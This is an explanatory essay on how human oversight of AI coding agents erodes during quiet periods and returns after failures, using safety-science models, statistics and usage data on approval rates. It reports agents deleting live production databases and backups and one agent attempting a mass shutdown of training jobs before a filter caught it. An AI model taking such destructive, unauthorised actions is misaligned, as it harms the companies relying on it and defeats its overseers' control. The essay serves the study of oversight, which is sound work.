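# Accident-driven cycles in AI oversight: erosion in quiet periods and restoration after failures

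## What an accident-driven cycle of oversight is

In an accident-driven cycle of oversight, organizations that run hazardous technology cut back their checks while nothing goes wrong, restore them after a serious failure, and start cutting again as the failure recedes into the past. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) described this pattern in ordinary firms in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, where they built and tested a model in which companies swing between periods of learning and forgetting. A serious error shifts their focus toward safety and away from other aims such as efficiency or innovation. Whether people who supervise AI systems behave the same way is a newer question.

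### The basic terms

Oversight here means the human and technical checks on what an AI system does: approval of its actions, monitoring, testing, limits on its access, and the power to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as the work of people who monitor a system and intervene when its processes, outputs or context of use create a risk. It judges oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a demanding standard because a person can routinely approve actions without lowering either. One kind of oversight can weaken while others hold, and the paper distinguishes three: real-time oversight, where a person corrects or halts single outputs; systemic oversight, where developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system; and compliance work, where officers enforce rules and contracts.

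The running example is a small company that adopts a coding agent, an AI system that writes code, runs commands and changes files with little help. In the first month, an engineer reads and approves every command. Nearly all of them are fine, so by the third month she reads one in ten, and by the sixth month nobody reads any. Then the agent mistakes the live customer database for a test copy and deletes it.

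The gradual decline in this story is invented, but failures like the one at its end have happened. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. In April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

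The safety margin is the distance between how a system is run and the point at which it fails seriously. The idea owes much to the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictured work as movement inside a space with a boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which control is lost. People steer by where they think the boundary is, which may be some distance from where it actually is. In the coding example, the margin consists of the engineer's approval, the agent's limited permissions and the backups. Dropping the approvals reduces the margin, but nobody sees a difference as long as the other defences hold.

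Erosion happens when the safety margin falls and the evidence about risk does not justify the fall. If six months of careful testing had shown that the agent could not reach the live database, requiring fewer approvals might have been reasonable, and so not erosion.

A visible failure is an accident or incident that decision-makers notice and attribute to the system or its oversight. A bug that corrupts one record in a thousand may never be noticed, in which case it doesn't lead anyone to restore oversight. When decision-makers do notice a failure, the check they restore depends on what they blame. In the PocketOS case, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the cloud provider's system let the command that destroyed the database destroy the backups too. A manager who blames the agent will bring back approvals, while one who blames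 the provider will move the backups elsewhere and may leave the agent as it was.

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The University of Utah's *A near miss* quotes almost the same definition from American safety bodies, who describe an unplanned event that caused no injury, illness or damage but could have. Anthropic has described a near miss from its own offices, in which a Claude agent attempted a mass shutdown that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors, but an automated filter flagged the commands before they ran. If someone records them, near misses provide information about the safety margin with little harm done.

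The hazard rate is the chance of an accident per unit of time, given that none has happened since the last one. Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as a limit over ever shorter intervals, which for a smooth distribution comes to

h(t) = f(t) / R(t),

where f(t) is the probability density of a failure at time t and R(t) is the probability of having reached t without one. The reason to bother with the formula is that a quiet record and a low hazard rate are different things. Suppose the company's hazard rate is 1% a month while the engineer reads everything. The chance of a year without an accident is 0.99 to the twelfth power, about 89%. If the hazard rate triples to 3% once she stops, the chance of a clean year is still about 69%. Most companies that made this mistake would get through the year and have nothing to show them that they had made it.

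### The four steps

The cycle begins when safety margins shrink, for reasons that include cost pressure and the reassurance of repeated success. People either remove a check or keep it but stop paying attention to it, which is harder to see from outside. Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) illustrate both. Users of the company's coding agent start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission prompts bypassed, and they approve 97% of the prompts they receive.

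A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The research vendor replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which testers blocked about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the numbers in support of an automated replacement. The decline is what one would expect from the coding example.

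Then a failure occurs. Its immediate trigger may be trivial and need not be new. The agent could have made the same mistake in the first month, when the engineer might have caught it. Rasmussen argued that an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour can trigger an accident that many earlier decisions have set up, and that if this trigger were blocked, another would often cause the accident instead.

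Then the checks return. In the example, the company reinstates approvals and removes the agent's power to delete data. The study of organizational oscillation covered 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, it found that a serious drug error led a firm to run more expansive clinical trials and publish more articles on the results.

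Finally, attention fades. Polidoro, who co-wrote the study, attributes this to the press and public moving on, and to early success in preventing a repeat, which creates a false sense of security. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* adds staff turnover, reorganization and changes of leadership. Fading attention is distinct from shrinking margins, although one leads into the other, because attention can fade while the margin stays the same. If the company has built its database so that no agent can delete it, the protection will still work even if everyone forgets why it is there. A cycle therefore occurs only when the restored oversight depends on people continuing to care.

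Something like the whole sequence can happen in a single afternoon. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work until it proved good and then leaving the work to it. Another said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it". They then had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the code was correct, in another third it had a silent defect that passed the checks participants could run, and in the rest it openly failed those checks.

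When a silent defect came directly after an open failure, participants dealt with it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they did so in 1 of 11. If the difference is real, a single success undid most of the alertness that followed the failure. The sample is very small, though, with only six people supplying the 11 cases, and the statistical test gave p = 0.046. Over the whole session, participants caught silent defects about equally often before and after an open failure (39% and 40%). This is suggestive evidence that alertness fades quickly in individuals, but it doesn't directly show what happens in organizations, which also have rules and records.

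### Three courses that are not cycles

Oversight could instead keep loosening without ever recovering, settle near a sensible level, or rise by a lasting step after each accident. The table illustrates each path with invented numbers, as if a company's safety margin could be measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Course | Before first accident | Just after | Five quiet years later | Just after second accident | Five quiet years later |
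|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Downward ratchet | 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Convergence | 50 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Lasting step | 20 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 |

A short record is not enough to distinguish these patterns. Before the first accident, a falling margin fits a cycle, a ratchet, or the early part of a convergence. Just after the accident, a cycle and a lasting step look the same. The quiet years that follow show whether the margin falls again, and a second accident shows whether the pattern repeats. Real histories may also mix these patterns, for instance when a margin falls back after every accident but never quite to the old level.

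The case for a ratchet, in which oversight does not fully recover after an accident, comes from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). This position paper reviews other research and argues that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Constant requests for permission produce approval fatigue. People who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train later systems on the responses of these weakened overseers. If its argument is right, an accident could bring back every rule on paper without bringing back the ability to catch errors. Researchers could test this by planting known errors before an accident and again after it. If the formal checks returned but the catch rate stayed down, that would point to a ratchet.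 The paper does not follow any organization through an accident and its aftermath.

There is also some evidence for convergence. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. These users may have changed how they check the agent rather than stopped checking it. This would count as convergence only if the margin levelled off before an accident forced it to, and if later accidents moved it only as far as they carried new information about the risk. More frequent interruptions do not settle this, because they may not come in time to prevent the worst errors.

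When people speak of learning from mistakes, they usually hope for a lasting step. UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that earlier research held that organizations either learn or do not, and that the finding of cycles contradicted this. The programming study contains a hint of a step. The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35 after the researchers showed them how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. However, everyone saw their results, so part of the gain may be practice, and a second round on the same day cannot show whether the gain lasted. Better evidence of a lasting step would be a margin still above its old level after a long quiet period, preferably after the people who remember the accident have left.

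### When fewer checks are not erosion

Observers cannot measure a safety margin directly, so they count what they can, such as approvals, reviewers or hours of testing. These counts can overstate or understate the margin.

Human approvals may fall because another safeguard has replaced them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check that the company was about to make the default blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6% over all sessions. On those figures, a company could drop almost every manual approval and still increase its safety margin. The result comes from the check's own developer, which still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, a fall in approvals would not establish erosion without evidence of how many dangerous actions get through.

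Checks can also rise after an incident and fall later for good reason. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a supervisor who can work on a project directly, with AI assistance, or hand it to an autonomous agent. Their starting point is that errors cluster: an agent that has misread a file may build its next actions on the misreading. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents for a while and the effect then decays. In simplified form,

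λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s),

where λ(t) is the incident rate at time t, μ is the rate that would hold with no earlier incidents, and the sum runs over past incidents at times s, each adding an amount φ that shrinks with age. Human checking weakens the added part but costs money, and so does each change of control.

In simulations, a policy that used the incident history to decide when to switch control between the human and the agent did better than leaving either permanently in charge. This advantage depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that checking reduces the spread of errors. In an exploratory test on records of coding agents, knowing the earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones, which supports the idea that incidents cluster.

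A supervisor who steps in after an error and steps back an hour later may be doing the right thing, although a plot of her checking would show the same peaks and troughs as a cycle of erosion and repair. Stepping back is sensible if the hazard rate has fallen by then and stays acceptable with less checking. In a cycle of erosion, she steps back because time has passed, and the danger is as large as before. The timescales also differ, since Yan and colleagues found that errors clustered within single coding sessions, whereas the firms in the pharmaceutical study changed over years, long enough for staff and priorities to shift.

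This leaves two questions about AI. One is whether oversight of AI systems would cycle or take one of the other courses, given that rival developers are under pressure to move fast and the systems keep changing between accidents. The other is whether a cycle would help if the worst failure were unrecoverable, leaving those affected unable to correct the mistake and restore the margin. PocketOS, by contrast, was back in service after 30 hours, and its founder could work out what had gone wrong and publish an account of it.

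## Why safety margins shrink while nothing goes wrong

The engineer in the coding example read fewer commands each month without ever deciding to accept a greater risk. Rasmussen's model explains why such small savings of effort, each sensible on its own, tend to add up and shrink the safety margin.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

In the model, the state of a workplace is a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically if the point crosses the first, and the workload is more than people will accept if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, where accidents happen.

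People have a good deal of freedom inside the space because no set of instructions covers every local circumstance. Rasmussen pointed out that civil servants can go on strike by working to rule. Staff keep trying small variations, such as changing the order of two steps or skipping a check on a busy day, and he compared these to the random movement of molecules in a gas. The variations would have no overall direction without two pressures. Management pushes for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both movements tend to bring the work closer to the third boundary.

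The pressure to maintain safety margins is weaker than the pressure to reduce cost and effort, because people feel cost and effort every day but feel an accident only when it happens. Safety campaigns can offset some of this pressure, but only while they continue. A wider margin may not last either. Rasmussen expected people to adapt to it and use it up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes.

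People act on where they think the third boundary is, so the model includes an error margin between the perceived boundary and the real one. The coding engineer might believe she is safe as long as the agent works on the test database. The real boundary depends on whether the agent can reliably distinguish the test database from the live one, which she has never had reason to check.

The safe limit for one person's work also depends on which defences other people have allowed to lapse, since a lapsed defence goes unnoticed while the others hold. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see the combined effect.

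He drew similar conclusions from court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These cases are persuasive evidence of how drift can happen but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because anyone who works backwards from a disaster will probably find lapsed defences, and courts don't report on organizations that drifted for a while and then stopped. The model also has no units, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a margin shrinks.

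Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals and added another line, the marginal boundary, which is the limit an organization treats as acceptable. Deliberately crossing it breaks a social norm, but most crossings do no harm, and people who have crossed it safely are inclined to do so again. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". When it goes on for a long time without a painful, well-publicized accident, the line gradually moves outward and what used to be a violation becomes normal practice. Such an accident moves the line back in a single step.

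In one example, hospital staff had got into the habit of starting operations before the patient's intensive-care bed was free, assuming one would open up in time. In one case the patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse, and the surgical team had to cancel the operation after giving the anaesthetic. The habit had presumably worked well enough until then, but it depended on slack elsewhere in the hospital. When every bed is full, a relative who is late to drive a discharged patient home can hold up an intensive-care transfer, then the recovery room, then an operating theatre. The same small delay now disrupts much more of the hospital's work, so a margin that used to be sufficient may no longer be.

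Cook and Rasmussen observed that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the real safety boundary is. The rarer a system's accidents are, the less often anyone learns where that boundary is, and the more time the limit people work to has to creep.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that a coding agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. If p is the chance of failure per run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

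(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, independent of the other runs, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%. If 1,000 companies each ran the agent 300 times, about 741 would have no failures and 259 would have at least one, although all had taken the same risk.

A company with a spotless record might turn the question round and ask how high p could be. One standard answer is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is good when p is small, gives

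p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a company whose system has a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 300 runs without a failure give a bound of about 1 in 100, ten times the true rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the company has only a 5% chance of completing that many in a row.

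| True chance of failure per run | Chance of 300 clean runs | Chance of 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |

A record of 300 clean runs is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100. It does little to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, since a clean record is likely at either rate. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally probable should end up about 57% confident in the safer one, which is little reason to stop checking if the difference between them matters.

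The formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that every run was equally risky. People who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder jobs and wider access, and the early runs provide little evidence about how it will perform under those conditions. If the engineer was reading the commands during the 300 runs, the clean record also reflects her work. The best evidence about the agent alone is then the list of mistakes she caught, which the company may never have kept.

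### Learning about rare dangers from experience

Someone who had done this arithmetic would be slow to relax after a few hundred quiet runs, but experiments suggest that most people who learn about a danger from their own experience relax quite quickly.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half of them read the outcomes and the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click for as long as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

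One of the six pairs closely resembles a decision about a safety check. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All the differences were in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give less weight to rare outcomes, and five were statistically significant.

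The clickers made a median of only 15 clicks across both buttons, and on average 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the pair described above, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that these small samples explained nearly the whole result. Prospect theory, the standard account of choices between described gambles, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted the theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely followed what the students had seen, with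 a median correlation of 0.97. On this view, the students' judgement was mostly sound, but they had seen too few outcomes, and those were misleadingly calm.

The largest review of such experiments partly supports this. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that reliance on small samples was the largest cause of the gap. But the gap remained when there was almost no sampling error. The review also found signs that people weigh probabilities differently after experience when one option is risky and the other is safe, which is roughly the choice between dropping a check and paying for it.

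The two explanations call for different remedies. If teams misjudge the risk only because each sees too few runs, pooling records across companies would help them judge it better. If people also discount rare events they have sampled adequately, more data won't be enough, and someone will have to enforce the check. *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* links this tendency, the feeling that "it won't happen to me", to the effort societies put into enforcing workplace safety rules.

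Long experience is not a sure protection either. In the 2004 experiment, the outcomes in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices and those in the first half only 59%, so students seem to have given recent outcomes more weight. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* applies this to physicians, who may have treated thousands of patients and still rely on the last few when they judge the risk of a rare side effect. However, *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme. That is mildly encouraging for severe accidents, though it is less clear that the effect extends to a disaster nobody in the organization has experienced.

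Most participants in these experiments played for small sums with no warning of what might happen. Companies have descriptions of the risks from risk assessments, insurers and news reports about other companies' deleted databases, and these may have the opposite effect. The experiments are better evidence about an engineer who has read the warnings once and sees a harmless command every few minutes than about companies.

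### How people's checks on AI agents change

This is unusually easy to observe in coding agents because the software records each approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Newcomers interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users.

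Anthropic sees this as a change of method rather than a loss of oversight, but interruptions are a doubtful measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons the company lists. A user could get much better at steering an agent toward working code without becoming any more likely to stop it from deleting a database.

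The rise in automatic approval has innocent explanations too. New users start with a setting that requires approval for everything, and some may just be slow to change a default they never wanted. Anthropic acknowledges this and also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Selection probably contributes as well, since anyone who gets through 750 sessions in a few months is a heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

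Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump at each release if users were giving the agent more latitude because each new model was more reliable. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that capability is not the whole explanation and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so it is sensitive to who is using the tool.

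Users also write standing permissions, which may be the closest example in these data of a safety margin that shrinks gradually. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing a type of command to run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allowed any command at all. Far more allowed any command that starts the programming languages Python or Node, which the company regards as essentially equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything that a direct command can. A user who writes such a rule may increase her exposure much more than she realizes.

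### When fewer checks are the right response

There is considerable support for the objection that agents have become more reliable and that checking everything they do wastes time. The same users who approved 97% of individual commands rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were still paying some attention and may have been directing it where it was most useful. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Separate Anthropic research on expertise found that people who know more about the subject get more work out of the agent per instruction and succeed more often.

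Success in these studies means roughly that the user got what she set out to get, sometimes with passing tests as evidence. A success rate measured this way reflects ordinary errors, but it would barely change if a disaster occurred once in a thousand runs.

A little arithmetic shows when the objection holds. Checking a run is worth the cost, on average, if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the run goes seriously wrong, q is the share of such failures that the check catches, L is the loss when one gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Say that reading the commands costs $2 of the engineer's time per run, that she would catch half of the serious mistakes, and that losing the database would cost $50,000. Checking then breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 12,500. If the agent is safer than that, she is right to stop. By the rule of three, though, it would take about 37,500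 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that it is.

If the company instead has good backups that the agent can't reach, a deletion would cost only $500. The break-even rate becomes 1 in 125, and 375 clean runs are enough. The same quiet year can therefore provide enough evidence to drop the check at one company and far too little at another. A company that accepted less than 95% confidence would need fewer runs in both cases, but the hundredfold difference would remain.

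The formula also shows how erosion can come to seem sensible. If the engineer's attention has slipped and she now catches 5% of serious mistakes instead of half, her reviews are worth a tenth of what they were. A manager who looks at the figures might reasonably abolish the reviews. By then most of the protection has gone, and he should have asked whether to restore her attention or replace it with something better.

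Rasmussen would have accepted part of the objection. He argued that working close to a boundary people know may be safer than insisting on an excessive margin that pressure will wear away unpredictably. Cook and Rasmussen say something similar about high-reliability organizations, citing American commercial aviation and nuclear power. These organizations keep their limits relatively fixed, and their staff share an accurate idea of how close to the limits they are working. An observer therefore cannot tell from the size of a margin whether it has eroded.

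A better test is whether the same people would have dropped the check if the system had been ten times as dangerous. If their evidence would probably have looked the same, they were not responding to reliability, and the cut was erosion even if the system later turns out to have been safe. Suppose a team relaxes after 300 clean runs of a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The team fails this test because, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about three-quarters of teams would have seen the same clean record and presumably relaxed too. A team passes if it planted known errors, or ran the agent many thousands of times on a copy of the live system, and would have kept the check had the results been bad.

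Outsiders can look for signs of whether a team relaxed its checks because of evidence or out of habit, even without knowing what anyone was thinking. When a company installs a new model or gives its agent access to more systems, much of the old record stops being relevant. A team that relaxed because of the evidence should then check more closely for a while, whereas one that relaxed out of habit will probably carry on as before. Teams that drop checks for good reason should also drop them first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

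The available figures on that last point are slightly worrying. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds. But the highly complex tasks include finding unknown security holes in software, while the simplest include editing a single line of code.

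## How a visible failure restores margins, and how the effect fades

After a coding agent deletes a company's live database, the company regains its safety margin only if somebody notices the failure and blames it on weak checks. The problem then has to hold managers' attention long enough for them to spend money on it and give someone the authority to slow other work down. Even then, the new practice may disappear when the people who introduced it leave, unless it also becomes a rule or a piece of equipment.

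### From the failure to the rule

People notice an error that deletes a database, but they easily overlook one that happens to do no harm. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, NASA investigated very little after the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam during a launch, and the next year the same fault destroyed Columbia. The Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020) summarizes a literature review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues that calls cases like the Atlantis launch spurious successes, in which the process was wrong but the outcome was fine.

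Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020), in *The more severe the merrier*, tested whether people learn more from the same error when it turns out worse. In their first experiment, 216 German university students read about mistakes and imagined having made them. In one story, a student finds, shortly before the deadline for a compulsory internship, that an official document is missing. The student sends it later in the mild version, has to take a less attractive internship in the moderate version, and graduates late in the severe version. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much they would learn from the mistake. The average was 2.42 for mild outcomes, 2.57 for moderate and 2.71 for severe.

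The second experiment used 121 adults with work experience and six stories based on errors that managers had reported, such as ordering materials from an outdated plan. After half an hour of unrelated puzzles, participants wrote down what they could remember. They scored an average of 1.57 out of 4 for errors that had ended badly and 1.23 for errors that had ended mildly. The difference is modest, and half the points were for remembering the outcome, so the result may partly show that bad endings are memorable. The researchers did not measure whether participants later made fewer errors.

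A very severe failure might hinder learning. In 1992, the management scholar Sim Sitkin proposed the "small losses" hypothesis, which holds that organizations learn most from modest failures because large ones provoke denial and defensiveness. Keith and colleagues found slight evidence of this. Participants who were prone to anxiety saw less value in errors with severe outcomes, though they remembered them about as well as others did. Studies of organizations have produced conflicting results.

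After noticing a failure, people may blame someone for it and leave the checks unchanged. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asks executives what share of their organizations' failures truly deserve blame. They usually say 2% to 5%, but they say 70% to 90% are treated as if they do. She concludes that many failures go unreported. A company that fires the coding engineer loses the person who knows best how the approvals lapsed, and her replacement will face the same stream of harmless commands.

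That attention then has to lead to more money and authority for safety work. After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA raised both the number and the status of its safety staff, according to Polidoro's article *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016). Status matters because a safety officer who cannot delay a launch can only advise against it. The article's other example is BP, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. A federal safety board pressed the company to focus more on safety, but courts later found that BP had kept cutting costs despite the risks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010.

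Political scientists call a failure large enough to reach government a focusing event. The term comes from John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda of the US Congress. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to events that are rare and harmful, affect a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field.

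A problem that reaches the agenda is still far from producing a law. In Kingdon's account, reform needs a recognized problem, an available solution and favourable politics at the same time, and an accident supplies only the problem. People who already have a proposal try to present it as a response to the accident, knowing they have little time. Their opponents have reason to delay until the alarm has passed and the discussion has turned to what reform would cost. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, says an event's effects are visible in the two years after it, though some come and go faster and others take much longer.

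Birkland has become more doubtful about how much governments learn in that time. His earlier work suggested that focusing events lead to learning about the "real" problem, a view he now calls "at best incomplete". An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend already under way, but it may also change nothing. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power. The rule that follows a failure may therefore depend as much on which proposals were ready as on what went wrong. His theory is also hard to use for prediction, because he can tell how much an event focused attention only from what happened afterwards.

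### What drug companies did after a serious error

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* is the most direct study of this sequence inside companies. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler began with qualitative material on NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and asked why an organization that had changed after a disaster would change back. They then tested their answer on all 146 drug firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States over the eight years of the study. This was a better test than a third NASA accident would have been, because a theory built on NASA would be expected to fit NASA.

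The study defined a serious error as a drug withdrawal for safety reasons, a refusal by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. UT Austin reports that 48 of the 146 firms had at least one such error. The researchers measured attention to safety by a firm's clinical trials and its scientific articles about them, and attention to innovation by its patent applications. After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly, while trials and articles rose. Both effects weakened with time.

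The push towards safety and the pull away from innovation go together because managers can make two opposite mistakes: launching a harmful product or holding back a good one. After a serious error they guard against the first, and *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* describes their attitude as launching nothing until someone has proved it safe. Some years later they will launch a product unless someone proves it unsafe. By then the burden of proof has moved to the people who want to stop a launch, which can happen even when every safety rule and job remains in place.

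The retreat from innovation after a failure also helps explain why the push for safety doesn't last. Managers immediately notice the cost of every product their firm holds back, so the imbalance Rasmussen described between daily costs and rare accidents soon returns.

Polidoro also argued that firms cannot give safety and other goals equal attention, and said there was "no single data point in our entire sample" to support the opposite view. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from counts of trials and patents. Clinical trials also test whether a drug works, so a firm that runs more of them may partly be pursuing sales. A firm could also have excellent safety monitoring that adds nothing to either count.

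Some of the pattern could also have a more ordinary explanation. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the company may run another trial to satisfy the agency. The number of trials would then rise, and fall again when that trial ended, even if nobody's attention had changed. The study provides some evidence against this explanation, because the shift towards safety extended to the firm's other products.

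Neither UT Austin's summary nor Polidoro's article reports the size of the changes or how many years they took to fade, so they are better evidence that firms relax than of how quickly they do. Eight years is also a short time to watch one firm learn, forget and learn again, and most of the 146 firms had no serious error in that period. The study supports each half of the cycle, but the claim that firms repeat the cycle rests more on the theory and on the example of NASA.

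### How quickly the effect fades

The best-known estimate of how fast organizations forget comes from *Failing to Learn?*, a study of rocket launches by Madsen and Desai (2010). According to strategy+business, it covered more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had already had a failure were less likely to fail on later launches than those that had not. Using a depreciation parameter, which reduces the influence of older launches, Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

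If knowledge disappears at a constant yearly rate, a share r kept each year leaves

rᵗ

after t years. At 89% a year, half the lesson of a failure is gone after about six years and 56% of it remains after five. At 34% a year, half the lesson of a success is gone in less than eight months. But University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes the researchers as finding little significant learning from success in the first place. The 34% is then a shaky figure, because it describes how fast a barely detectable effect went away.

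A more basic problem is that the method can produce evidence of learning where none occurred. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's paper among several that estimate the chance of failure from running totals of an organization's past successes and failures. *The Empirics* tested this method on simulated data in which every event had the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In one series of 1,000 events, the regression estimate was that each past failure had cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, a statistically significant result. Across 1,000 such series, false positives like this were far more common than the 5% that the significance test should allow.

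The running totals are part of the cause. In any series, the events with exactly two earlier failures are a run of successes ending with the third failure, because every later event has at least three failures before it. Every group of events with the same number of earlier failures follows this pattern, except perhaps the last. Within each group, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, so success appears to lead to failure. But the true failure rate never rises, and the regression can fit this only by making past failures look protective.

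The paper then used a different method on liver transplants, comparing the few operations that followed a failure with others. It found little evidence of learning, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another one more likely. The paper did not reanalyse the launches, and it noted that additional controls can weaken the problem. Madsen and Desai's finding is therefore in doubt but not refuted, and 89% is not a reliable estimate of the rate at which organizations remember their failures. The same doubt applies to *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, a study of heart surgeons that used the same kind of running totals.

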